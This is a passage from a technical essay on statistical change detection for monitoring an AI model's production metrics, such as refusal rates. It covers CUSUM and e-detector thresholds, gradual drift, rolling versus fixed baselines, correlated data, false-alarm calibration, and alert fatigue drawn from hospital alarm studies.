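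Software can also group alarms from the same segment if their CUSUM charts last restarted at about the same time, which suggests that the changes began together. Grouping reduces the number of notifications, but it can greatly change the share that are false. Suppose one outage produces 20 correct alarms and two unrelated streams produce a false alarm each, so 2 of the 22 alarms (9%) are false. If the 20 correct alarms are grouped into one notification, two of the three remaining notifications are false.

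To control the share of flagged groups that are false alarms, the company has to test groups from the start. It can define the groups in advance, for example one for each segment, then average the e-detector values within each group and apply e-d-BH to the averages. An average of valid e-detectors is also valid, however strongly the metrics depend on one another.

This need not delay detection. With 25 groups of 40 metrics, reporting one group requires its metrics' values to average 22,500, or total 900,000. A single changed metric therefore needs to reach 900,000, just as it would if e-d-BH tested all 1,000 streams separately. If ten metrics in the group change equally, each needs to reach 90,000, which is also the same as in separate testing. The engineer then gets one report instead of ten, and the error limit applies to the number of problems they have to investigate.

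### Scoring more responses from small segments

None of these methods adds evidence about a small segment that changes by itself. After the rise to 3%, the Portuguese segment provides about 0.22 nats of evidence a day, and only more responses can increase that.

Often the company has more responses that it hasn't scored. Suppose it scores 5% of its traffic, so the 100 scored Portuguese responses come from 2,000. Scoring 1,000 of them would cut the delay from 62 days to about six. At Li's price for a strong judge, the extra 900 would cost about $1.40 a day.

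If the budget is fixed, the company can take those 900 scored responses a day from a large segment. In a segment with 30% of the traffic, it would detect the same rise in about two days with the current 3,000 scored responses a day, and in three days with 2,100. That extra day seems acceptable if the company can detect the rise 56 days sooner in the Portuguese segment.

Hait derives an allocation for the stratified design that also favors small segments. If the segments are equally variable, each segment's share of the sample should be proportional to its traffic share raised to the power 2/3. The segment with 30% of the traffic then gets about ten times as many scored responses as the one with 1%, instead of 30 times as many. This allocation minimizes the width of the combined interval, which isn't quite the company's goal. To detect the same change with the same delay in every segment,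 the company should score equal numbers of responses from each.

The allocation can also respond to the data. When an operator can observe only *r* streams at a time, Liu and colleagues describe choosing the ones with the highest chart values. The company could do this with its human graders, who can cover only a few segments a day. Hait shows that the segments' confidence sequences remain valid as long as each choice depends only on past results and not on the response about to be scored. Every segment still needs a continuing share of the grading, because a problem can begin in a segment whose chart is at zero. Since the graded sample no longer matches the traffic, the company has to reweight it before calculating an overall rate.

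If a segment produces only 100 responses a day, the company cannot score more than those, but it can send the assistant a fixed set of Portuguese prompts as often as it likes.

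## Detecting gradual drift

Gradual drift is a change that builds up in small steps, none of which is noticeable alone. For example, the refusal rate might creep up because engineers keep adding small cautions to the assistant's instructions or because users slowly change what they ask. Most of the changes discussed so far have been sudden, as when an update raises the refusal rate overnight.

Suppose the daily refusal count in the billing stream, normally 20 per 1,000 questions, drifts up by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The standard deviation is about 4.4 refusals, so the expected count rises by one roughly every 23 days. After a year, the refusal rate has risen from 2% to 3.6%.

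An engineer who compares each week's average with the previous week's will probably miss a drift of 0.07 standard deviations a week, because the standard error of the difference is √(2/7), or about 0.53 standard deviations. With limits at three standard errors, the chance of an alarm is 0.29% a week, compared with 0.27% when nothing is changing. This chance doesn't rise as the drift continues, because the previous week's average has drifted too.

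Comparing weeks further apart works better. At a gap of 13 weeks, the average difference is 0.91 standard deviations, or 1.7 standard errors, and at 52 weeks it is 6.8 standard errors. Chauvin and colleagues' rule for API endpoints, which compares the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, suits sudden model updates but would be poor at detecting a drift like this one.

### The delay for a steady drift

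A detector with a fixed baseline can add up the evidence from the whole drift. If its likelihood ratio matches the drift exactly, the delay follows from three steps:

1. On day *i* of the drift, the average is slope × *i* standard deviations above the baseline. For normally distributed data, a shift of *δ* standard deviations supplies *δ*²/2 nats of evidence on average, so day *i* supplies slope² × *i*²/2.
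2. The squares of the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to about *n*³/3. The total evidence after *n* days is therefore about slope² × *n*³/6.
3. The alarm comes when this total reaches the logarithm of the likelihood-ratio threshold *A*. Solving for *n* gives

delay ≈ (6 × log *A* / slope²)^(1/3)

For a threshold of one million and a slope of 0.01, the delay is about 94 days. By then the metric has moved 0.94 standard deviations, and the billing stream's refusal rate is about 2.4%. A sudden shift of the same size would take a third as long to detect, because evidence would accumulate at the full daily rate from the start.

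Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derive the same formula and prove that no detector with the same ARL can do much better as false alarms become very rare. The delay still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12 days in this example.

The cube root makes the delay less sensitive to the slope. A drift one-tenth as fast takes 436 days to detect, less than five times as long, and by then the metric has moved only 0.44 standard deviations. A stricter threshold, ten times as high, adds only five days.

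Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend the argument to changes that follow other patterns. In general, the delay is the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach log *A*. Evidence accumulates quickly when a change accelerates, as at the start of a pandemic wave. But if a change fades so quickly that the daily evidence shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the total grows only like log *n*, and detection becomes extremely slow.

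The 90-day resets proposed earlier for e-d-BH could erase the evidence of gradual drift a few days before the alarm. Because the drift is large by then, a restarted detector would need only about 26 more days to raise the alarm, provided the company keeps the old baseline when it resets the detector.

### Do ramps need their own detectors?

The next table compares several charts on the same drift, all with a fixed baseline. The limits of the Shewhart and EWMA charts give an ARL of about one million days. The other charts use a likelihood-ratio threshold of one million, which guarantees an ARL of at least one million days.

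| Chart | Estimated delay | Drift by then, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 277 days | 2.8 |
| CUSUM designed for a sudden shift of 2 standard deviations | 137 days | 1.4 |
| CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 | 103 days | 1.0 |
| CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.65 | 98 days | 1.0 |
| EWMA with a weight of 0.05 | about 85 days | 0.85 |
| Detector designed for this exact drift | 94 days | 0.94 |

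The Shewhart chart is by far the slowest to detect the drift, as it was for small sudden shifts. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation keeps restarting until the drift reaches half a standard deviation, on day 50. It then climbs faster and faster and reaches the threshold about 53 days later. The EWMA chart lags about 19 days behind the drift, but its averaging cuts the noise to 0.16 standard deviations.

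The EWMA chart isn't really better than the detector designed for the drift. The likelihood-ratio thresholds are conservative (the CUSUM designed for 0.65 has an actual ARL of about ten million days), and the estimates for those charts leave out chance fluctuations, which tend to trigger the alarm earlier. Differences of about ten days between the last four rows therefore mean little.

A well-chosen ordinary CUSUM is only about 4% slower than the specialized detector, so a company that already runs CUSUM charts for small shifts gains little speed by adding charts for ramps. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, their slope detector was also not significantly faster than methods designed for sudden shifts. But the linear drift chart in *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, estimates the slope from the data and detected drifts sooner than the equivalent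 chart for sudden shifts over a wide range of slopes.

In both studies, specialized detectors were better at dating the start of a drift. The CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation last restarts around day 50, so an engineer who took that as the start would look for the cause among updates made about seven weeks after the drift began. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) describes a similar error, in which ordinary change-point methods reported a single change near the middle of a gradual transition.

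To date the start of a drift correctly, Cao and colleagues use a detector that tests every possible starting day. For each one, it weights later observations in proportion to the time since that day, so an observation 90 days after the start counts ninety times as much as one a day after it. The estimated slope also helps predict when a metric will cross a limit. They used the estimated start and slopes to predict the total lifetimes of simulated aircraft engines, with an average error of around 10%.

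Charting the daily differences makes a slow ramp harder to detect. It turns the ramp into a constant shift, but the shift is only 0.01, and subtracting one noisy value from another raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.41. When Cao and colleagues tried this on one of the engine sensors, the trend almost disappeared.

Pooling streams detects gradual drift sooner than monitoring one stream alone. In the paper's simulations, 10 of 100 streams drifted by 0.01 standard deviations per observation, and the detectors were set to run for an average of 5,000 observations before a false alarm. The pooled detector took 54 observations to raise an alarm, or 39 if it also learned which streams were likely to have changed. By the formula, one stream alone would take about 80.

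If the company doesn't know whether a problem will arrive suddenly or slowly, it can use one chart for both. Choi and Lee (2014) report in *GLR Charts for Simultaneously Monitoring a Sustained Shift and a Linear Drift* that their combined chart performed better overall than CUSUM charts and other alternatives across a wide range of shifts and slopes.

A chart designed for a specific pattern of change can detect it much faster, but only if the shift follows that pattern. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the CUSCORE, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, simulated a shift that began at one standard deviation and quickly faded to a quarter of that. CUSUM took 128 observations to detect it, while a chart that weighted the data to match the fading pattern took 69. When the shift was three times as large, the matched chart was slower, taking 9.2 observations while CUSUM took 6.3.

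Most of this evidence comes from normally distributed data. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) tested classifiers in 15 scenarios of linear drift, comparing a moving-window test with a sequential test that considers every possible starting point. Both tests detected the drift in every scenario. The moving-window test detected it faster on average with one of the two distance measures, but the sequential test never raised a false alarm.

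### Fixed and rolling baselines

All the delays in the table assume a fixed baseline, but keeping the baseline fixed causes repeated alarms when a metric changes for good reasons. Suppose the company tells its assistant to refuse billing questions from users who haven't logged in, and the refusal rate rises by one standard deviation, to about 2.4%. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.65 will raise an alarm about a month later. If it restarts with the old baseline, it will raise another about every month after that. With 100 such streams, the company would get three alarms a day. These alarms are statistically correct, but they keep reporting changes the company has already approved.

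A rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous 30 days, stops these alarms but also adapts to harmful drift. If a metric drifts upward by 0.01 standard deviations a day, its value averages only 0.155 standard deviations above the 30-day baseline, and this gap never grows. The same CUSUM subtracts 0.325 from each day's standardized deviation before adding it to the running sum, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

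With a rolling baseline, even a sudden change is visible only until the baseline adjusts to it. If a metric jumps by one standard deviation, a Shewhart chart with three-standard-deviation limits and a 30-day rolling baseline has roughly a one in four chance of raising an alarm before that happens.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulated group of five AI agents. Each agent used GPT-4o mini and a database of remembered answers, and learned by asking the others questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about today's weather would.

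The researchers converted the agents' responses into vectors, summarized the whole group's behavior at each step as a single number, and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. When the limits were fixed using steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents kept learning, but the number stayed mostly within rolling limits based on the previous 200 steps.

A flat chart can hide a drop in accuracy. In another version of the system, where the agents kept their first answers instead of updating them, the group's behavior quickly stabilized, but its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

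Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting shift fills the rolling window, the chart's alarm rate returns to its normal false alarm rate. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same weakness, although it retains the evidence accumulated while the window was filling. A rolling baseline can also absorb a deliberate change if the change is slow enough.

The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate change without extra alarms and reliably detect harmful drift. Their proof covers only rolling and fixed limits, and it assumes that normal observations are independent and identically distributed, which the paper acknowledges was not true even in the simulation. They also calculated the summary number from all the steps, including later ones that a live monitor wouldn't have yet.

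I find the conjecture plausible for a monitor that uses only the metric, because a harmful rise from 2% to 2.4% can look exactly like an approved one. But a company can also use update logs, test results and people's judgment of whether a change is acceptable to decide when the baseline should move.

### Keeping a permanent reference

The simplest solution is to run two charts on each stream, one with a rolling baseline and one with a permanent reference. In the billing example, the rolling chart would miss the slow drift, but the permanent-reference chart would raise an alarm after about 98 days. Doubling both thresholds to offset the extra false alarms would delay that alarm by only a day or two.

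An alarm from the rolling chart suggests a recent change, which may need attention today. If only the permanent chart raises an alarm, the problem has probably been building for months and can usually wait for a weekly review. The permanent chart's reference has to allow for seasonal patterns, or an ordinary December will look like drift.

This arrangement doesn't stop the repeated alarms about approved changes. To stop them, the company has to update the permanent reference, and it should do so only after someone has reviewed the change. Updating it automatically after every alarm would turn it into a slow rolling baseline.

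### When reviewers approve one small step after another

Review alone isn't enough either. Suppose an engineer reviews the billing stream after each alarm, decides that a rise of 0.4 percentage points is harmless, and resets the baseline. Four such decisions in a year would let the refusal rate climb from 2% to 3.6%, even though the engineer approved each rise.

Drug regulators know this problem as bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, quality can decline steadily over a series of approvals. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for updates to diagnostic models. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model catches) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) without worsening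 the other by more than five percentage points.

In one simulation, each update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measures switched places with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, yet every two updates left both measures 1.25 points worse. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let the model deteriorate. Two policies that required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version kept the deterioration under control.

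When updates are compared only with the original version, an update can lose most of the model's later gains and still pass. For this reason, that policy performed worst in a second simulation, in which updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in this simulation, so the danger of that policy depends on how often bad updates occur.

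These simulations assumed a constant patient population and tested planned updates, not drift in live traffic. Still, they are good evidence that a company should keep its old references when it approves a new baseline.

### Capping the total movement

A cap limits how far a metric may move from an approved version, however many small steps the metric takes. For example, the company could require a full review if the 30-day average refusal rate on billing questions rises more than half a percentage point above the approved rate. The cap is a tolerance like the one in Richter and colleagues' test, but it applies to total movement.

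With the drift in the example, the 30-day average would reach the cap after about four months. That is slower than the CUSUM, but the cap is about six standard errors above the normal rate, so false alarms would be extremely rare. Engineers can also easily explain the cap to the people who decide what refusal rate is acceptable.

The cap on total drift fails if every minor approval resets it. If the company accepts three separate rises of 0.2 points, the total of 0.6 points exceeds the limit, even though each rise was well under it. The company should therefore measure drift from the last version that passed a full evaluation, and reset the total only after another full evaluation.

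### Periodic full evaluations

In a full evaluation, the company could give the same large set of prompts to the current assistant and the approved version. This avoids the rolling baseline's problem because the approved version doesn't drift. If that version is no longer available, the company can use its stored answers, but it should rescore them with the current judge in case the judge has changed.

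After 90 days, the drift in the billing stream amounts to about four extra refusals per 1,000 questions. In the earlier example with Spanish medical questions, the difference between two runs of the same 1,000 prompts had a standard deviation of about 3.2 refusals. If results on the billing prompts vary by the same amount, a single run of each version could easily miss the drift. Averaging ten runs of each would cut the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.0, so the drift would be about four standard errors.

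A quarterly evaluation on fixed prompts can help a reviewer decide whether to reset the baseline. If refusals have risen in live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, the most likely explanation is that users are asking different questions, and a new baseline may be reasonable. If refusals have risen on both, the assistant has probably changed, and resetting the baseline would hide the problem. The evaluation can't replace continuous monitoring, because a problem that started the day after an evaluation would go unnoticed for three months.

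## Setting thresholds on real data

The guarantees in the earlier sections hold only if the method's assumptions about normal data are true. A standard CUSUM chart assumes that responses are independent, that the normal refusal rate stays constant, and that the operator knows this rate exactly. In production, all three assumptions are usually false.

### Observations that depend on one another

Suppose the 1,000 daily billing questions come from 250 users who ask four each. If the correlation between two outcomes for the same user is 0.3, the variance of the daily refusal count is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. Limits meant to be three standard deviations from the average are then only 2.2 standard deviations away. An unchanged stream crosses them on 2.9% of days instead of 0.27%, so 1,000 such streams produce about 30 false alarms a day instead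 of 2.7. The company can avoid this by calculating the standard deviation from each user's total instead of from single responses.

Neighboring days can also resemble each other, for example when a fault in the payment system brings in unusual questions all week. CUSUM then adds up several high days as if they were independent. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.3 and fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum is (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 1.86, times as large as with independent days. In effect, this divides the logarithm of the threshold by 1.86. A likelihood-ratio threshold of 1,000 then gives only about as much protection against false alarms as a threshold of 41 would with independent days.

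Overlapping windows create dependence even if the days are independent. If the company charts a seven-day average every day, neighboring averages have a correlation of about 0.86. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves a false-alarm bound for overlapping windows, but the bound must include a dependence factor equal to the window's length. Here the company can avoid the overlap without losing anything by charting the daily values, because CUSUM already adds up evidence across days.

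### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose the refusal rate on billing questions is normally 1.8% on weekdays and 2.5% on weekends, when a different mix of people write in. The average is still 2%, and the upper three-standard-deviation limit is still 33.3 refusals. But that limit is too loose on weekdays and too tight on weekends, when each stream has about a 5% chance of a false alarm per day. With 1,000 such streams, there would be nearly 50 false alarms each weekend day.

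A model's performance might follow cycles even when its inputs stay the same. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They report that daily and weekly rhythms explain 20% of the variance in the average score, with a swing of 14 percentage points from peak to trough. They suggest that the provider may save computing power when demand is high.

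This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study has the same multiple-testing problem as a dashboard. It compared about 87 frequencies with separate 5% thresholds, so about four would pass by chance, and six did. The averages also vary little more than averages of ten random scores would if there were no cycle. Still, the advice to collect data over whole weeks is sound for any baseline, since users' habits follow a weekly cycle.

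### A baseline estimated from 5,000 responses

The company's 2% figure for the normal refusal rate is an estimate, perhaps from five days of 1,000 responses each. Its standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/5,000), or 0.2 percentage points, which is a fifth of the one-point rise the company wants to detect.

This error doesn't average out over time as noise in the daily counts does, because every later check uses the same baseline and so is wrong in the same direction. The table shows the effect on the CUSUM chart that the company updates after every response, with a threshold of about 1,600.

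| True normal rate, when the estimate is 2% | ARL | Average delay for a one-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | about 45 years | 4.3 days |
| 2.0% | about 1,000 days | 3.0 days |
| 2.2% | about 100 days | 2.2 days |
| 2.4% | about 20 days | 1.8 days |

About 16% of baselines will be too low by at least one standard error. If the company runs 1,000 such charts, it should expect about six false alarms a day instead of one, mostly from the same streams, whose baselines are too low. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 80,000 responses, or 80 days of data.

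Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found the same problem in simulations. They designed CUSUM charts for an ARL of 100 observations, and when the baseline came from 50 observations, more than 20% of the charts had an actual ARL below 50. Their solution raises the threshold to allow for the error:

1. Estimate the baseline and the threshold from past data in the usual way.
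2. Resample the past data with replacement many times, and estimate a new baseline and threshold from each resample.
3. For each resample, calculate how far its threshold falls short of the one needed when the data follow the original estimate but the chart uses the resample's baseline.
4. Raise the original threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of resamples.

About 90% of charts then have at least the intended ARL. The delay rose only slightly in the simulations, but it rises more for charts with very rare false alarms. For the billing stream, the same protection requires a threshold of roughly 800,000 instead of 1,600, which about doubles the delay to 6,000 responses. With a baseline of 80,000 responses, the threshold would be about 4,300 and the delay about 3,400 responses.

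### A monitor that raised alarms in every run

Real data sometimes break the assumptions so badly that the guarantee is worthless. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a conformal monitor that bets on whether new observations are unusual. They used it with three forecasting models on five public datasets covering transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and traffic. An adapter corrected each model's forecasts as the true values arrived, and the adapter's errors were fed to the monitor, which controlled when to speed up adaptation.

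The monitor's level was 5%. If the errors had been exchangeable, with every ordering equally likely, about seven of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have triggered an alarm. All 135 runs triggered alarms, between 18 and 1,340 times each.

To check for a fault in the monitor itself, Han and Qu fed it independent synthetic scores. It raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs under each condition. They then put the adapter back and gave the whole system synthetic data with no drift. All 60 runs triggered alarms, the first within 67 steps.

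Replacing the martingale with e-detectors didn't help. On the same faulty p-values, the e-detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000.

*The Premise Is the Problem*, an October 2026 follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues, traced the alarms on drift-free data to the adapter's estimate of the noise. The scores rose gradually while the adapter was still learning this estimate, so each new score looked slightly more unusual than the earlier ones. When the researchers let the adapter learn for 2,000 steps before monitoring began, none of the 60 runs triggered an alarm.

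That didn't explain the alarms on real data, which continued in all 45 runs even with a fixed noise estimate. A second cause was overlap between the sets of true values used to score the forecasts. The models forecast 96 steps ahead at every step, so two consecutive sets share 95 of their 96 entries. In a controlled simulation, this overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The unadapted models' errors also triggered alarms in all 45 runs, so the adapter can't have been the only cause.

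Han and colleagues also tried a CUSUM chart calibrated for dependence. They used the first 6,000 scores of each run to estimate how much long sums vary, and found a long-run standard deviation typically about six times the ordinary one. The chart still raised alarms in every run on four of the five datasets (144 of 180 runs) and in none on the fifth. Its first alarm came after a median of 5,076 steps, compared with 167 for a chart that assumed independence.

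Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct. "Clean" meant only that the researchers hadn't corrupted the data, and they didn't claim that nothing changed. In the weather data, 6,000 steps cover about six weeks, so the chart later ran on data from other seasons. The synthetic experiments are therefore better evidence of false alarms than the 135 out of 135 result on real data.

These were also forecasting systems, not language models. Their consecutive observations shared 95 of 96 values. Refusals don't overlap in this way, so a chart of daily refusals shouldn't fail this badly. The closest parallels in language model monitoring are rolling averages and products that update themselves from user feedback.

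### When an alarm changes the data

In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the adapter more responsive for 50 steps. During a difficult stretch of the weather data, alarms came every five to ten steps, so the adapter never returned to its normal responsiveness. When a large error arrived, the system amplified it. For one model, the final average error was between 2.6 and 3.1, compared with 0.36 without the monitor.

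Adaptation can also hide a change from the monitor. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, the adapter compensated for it within 96 steps. An e-detector monitoring the unadapted model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs with the shift, and in none of the 45 matching runs without it. The e-detector did not detect the shift in any of the 45 runs when it monitored the adapter's errors instead. A company whose product corrects itself should therefore also monitor a frozen copy of the model.

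Even a correct alarm may not indicate the right response. With realistic delays in the feedback, switching to the unadapted model after an alarm cut the error by about 30% when the feedback was corrupted, but doubled it when the change was real. The company should test an automatic rollback by triggering it deliberately when nothing is wrong and measuring the damage.

### Repairing the chart

To remove a cycle, the company can estimate the normal refusal rate separately for weekdays and weekends, or for each hour of the week, and calculate each likelihood ratio from the matching rate. This restores the usual guarantee if the pattern repeats and the remaining variation is independent. It adds almost no delay, but it needs a longer baseline. Five thousand responses spread over the week's 168 hours leave only about 30 for each hour, so a few broad groups or a smooth curve will usually work better.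 Holidays need to be handled separately.

For dependence between days, the company can use a conditional likelihood ratio, which compares how probable today's value is *given yesterday's*. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, give the formula for data in which each value depends on the one before. If only the average shifts, the procedure is simple:

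1. Estimate the correlation between neighboring days, say 0.3.
2. Subtract 0.3 times yesterday's deviation from the baseline from today's deviation.
3. Run an ordinary CUSUM on what remains, designed for 0.7 times the original shift.

The ARL guarantee then holds again if the model of the dependence is right. But the shift is smaller relative to the noise, so the delay grows by a factor of 1.86, from 3.1 to 5.8 days for the billing stream with a threshold of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the delay would triple.

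Raising the ordinary chart's threshold works about as well as modeling the dependence when a shift lasts, but it can miss short shifts. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compared the approaches on network traffic, where many changes were temporary. The detector that modeled the dependence found the most changes, while the one with raised thresholds lost power mainly on changes that were hard to detect.

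Thinning means using only observations far enough apart to be nearly independent. If the company keeps every third day's observation, the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.027, and the usual guarantee holds approximately. The delay is about eight days, longer than with the conditional ratio, but the company doesn't need to model the dependence in detail.

Han and colleagues proved that thinning the scores to every 96th one restores the guarantee in their controlled simulation when the scoring rule is fixed. On real data, they compared equal numbers of consecutive and thinned scores from the same runs. The consecutive scores triggered an alarm in 63% of replays and the thinned scores in 3%. In live use, however, a thinned monitor still raised alarms in 11 of 45 runs, so thinning only partly solved the problem.

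### Calibrating on the company's own history

The company can also measure how often its monitor raises false alarms, using a replay:

1. Choose past periods with no known incidents or updates, and set the baselines using only earlier data.
2. Run the production code on those periods, including its late labels and restarts.
3. Count the alarms and adjust the thresholds.
4. Check the new thresholds on another period.

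A replay includes every kind of dependence in the data, known or not. But it gives only an estimate of the false alarm rate, which applies only if the future resembles the past. An alarm in a "quiet" period may reflect a real change that nobody noticed. If the company throws out every period with an alarm, the remaining history will make any threshold look safe. The replay adds no detection delay, but raising the threshold does. In the billing stream, each tenfold increase in the threshold adds about a day.

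Replaying the days in shuffled order helps find the cause of excess alarms. If the excess disappears, it came from dependence between days, cycles or drift. If it remains, the problem is probably in the baseline, the assumed distribution or the code.

In an A/A test, the company randomly assigns users to two identical copies of the assistant and monitors the difference between them. Because the copies are identical, every alarm is false, and hidden changes in users don't confuse the result because they affect both groups. The test therefore estimates the false alarm rate, but only for comparisons between simultaneous groups, so it can't validate a chart that compares today with last month. If the company later uses the same even split to compare an old version with a new one, it will need about four times as many responses to detect a given change as it would with a chart that compares all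 the traffic with a known baseline.

A block bootstrap produces more history than the company has:

1. Remove the cycles and cut the history into blocks, such as two-week periods, that are longer than the dependence lasts.
2. Join randomly chosen blocks into long artificial histories, keeping all the streams from the same dates together.
3. Run the monitor on each history and record the time to the first alarm.
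4. Raise the threshold until the average time reaches the intended ARL.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists shuffling individual observations as a common mistake with dependent data, because it destroys the dependence the threshold has to allow for. The block bootstrap preserves dependence within blocks, but its guarantee holds only approximately and requires many blocks. When Han and colleagues tried it on independent data, with 6,000 scores cut into blocks of 500, 62% of runs raised a false alarm, because twelve blocks contain too few of the rare patterns that cause false alarms. The delay depends on the resulting threshold, and with a correlation of 0.3 it should grow by about the same factor of 1.86.

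Simulation can also help avoid thresholds that are too strict. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, unadjusted thresholds produced too many false alarms, while the Bonferroni correction was stricter than the simulated thresholds. The simulation method assumes that the data are stable when nothing has changed, so drift and cycles still need to be dealt with.

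### How many quiet days are enough

If the false alarm rate is *r* per stream-day, the chance of no alarms in *N* independent stream-days is about exp(−*rN*). This is 5% when *rN* = 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one per 1,000 stream-days, the company therefore needs 3,000 stream-days without an alarm.

A monitor whose true rate is exactly one in 1,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the company needs about 20,000 stream-days of data for an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below one in 1,000. The monitor passes if it raises no more than 12 alarms in that data. With 1,000 independent streams, collecting the data takes 20 days.

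The streams aren't independent, because the company computes 40 metrics from the same conversations. If the metrics within each of the 25 segments were perfectly correlated, collecting 3,000 independent stream-days would take 120 calendar days instead of three. A few days of data also can't reveal a monthly cycle, however many streams there are, and charts that have just started at zero raise fewer false alarms than they will later.

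The company can't realistically check the whole system's false alarm rate by waiting. The earlier e-d-BH settings guarantee an average of at least 900 days before a false alarm, and verifying that would take 2,700 quiet days, or more than seven years. But the company can check lower thresholds, which detectors reach more often. If the assumptions hold, an unchanged stream's e-detector has at most a 10% chance of reaching 900 within 90 days. If 20% of the streams reach 900 in a quiet quarter, and the excess isn't just one group of related metrics moving together, the company shouldn't trust the guarantee at 900,000 either. A share below 10% is reassuring but doesn't prove that the guarantee holds, because the 10% limit is loose enough to hide a moderate problem.

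## From alarms to human attention

Even a correct alarm doesn't help if nobody investigates it. Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to ignore or switch off alerts after many false or useless ones. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from hospitals, where patient monitors sound all day and a missed alarm can be fatal.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. The study itself recorded every alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days, and the monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. In a more recent audit, *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, staff acted on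 5% of 600,452 monitor alarms.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 children to measure how the nurses responded to alarms. The researchers counted an alarm as valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and as actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. Removing every invalid alarm would have raised the actionable share to 17%. Statistical error control in model monitoring has the same limit, because it can't remove alarms about real changes that don't matter.

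The next table shows the estimated time a nurse outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm.

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This pattern fits alert fatigue but doesn't prove it. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, and nurses with noisy monitors may have responded slowly because they were busier. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster in the noisiest group than in the quietest (8.3 minutes against 9.8), but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer in the noisiest group, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the quietest.

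### Alerts from a prediction model

Sepsis alerts are closer to model monitoring, because software repeatedly scores every patient and raises an alert when a score crosses a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied one such model in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged developed sepsis. When they instead judged each score by whether sepsis began within four hours, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

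Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap for the same model in 31,951 hospitalizations. There were six false alerts for every true one when each hospitalization counted once, and 24 when each prediction counted separately. A company that reports the precision of its alerts should state whether it counts alerts, streams or days.

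This arithmetic applies directly to AI monitoring, where real changes are also rare and checks are frequent. The findings on nurses' response times apply less well. A nurse may hear 80 alarms in two hours and need only a glance to dismiss one, while an engineer may get five alerts a month and spend half a day on each. The nurses also needed a doctor's order to change an alarm's limits, but an engineer can often mute an alert without asking anyone, so fatigue in an AI team would probably show up more as muted alerts than as slow responses.

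The work of security analysts and on-call software engineers is closer to that of teams running AI models, since each alert can start a long investigation. No published study seems to have measured how teams that run AI models respond as their false alarms increase. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers and concluded that research often overlooks the challenges practitioners face. A company can collect its own evidence by recording how long each alert waits for a response, how many alerts engineers close without investigating, and which ones they mute.

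### From an alert budget to a threshold

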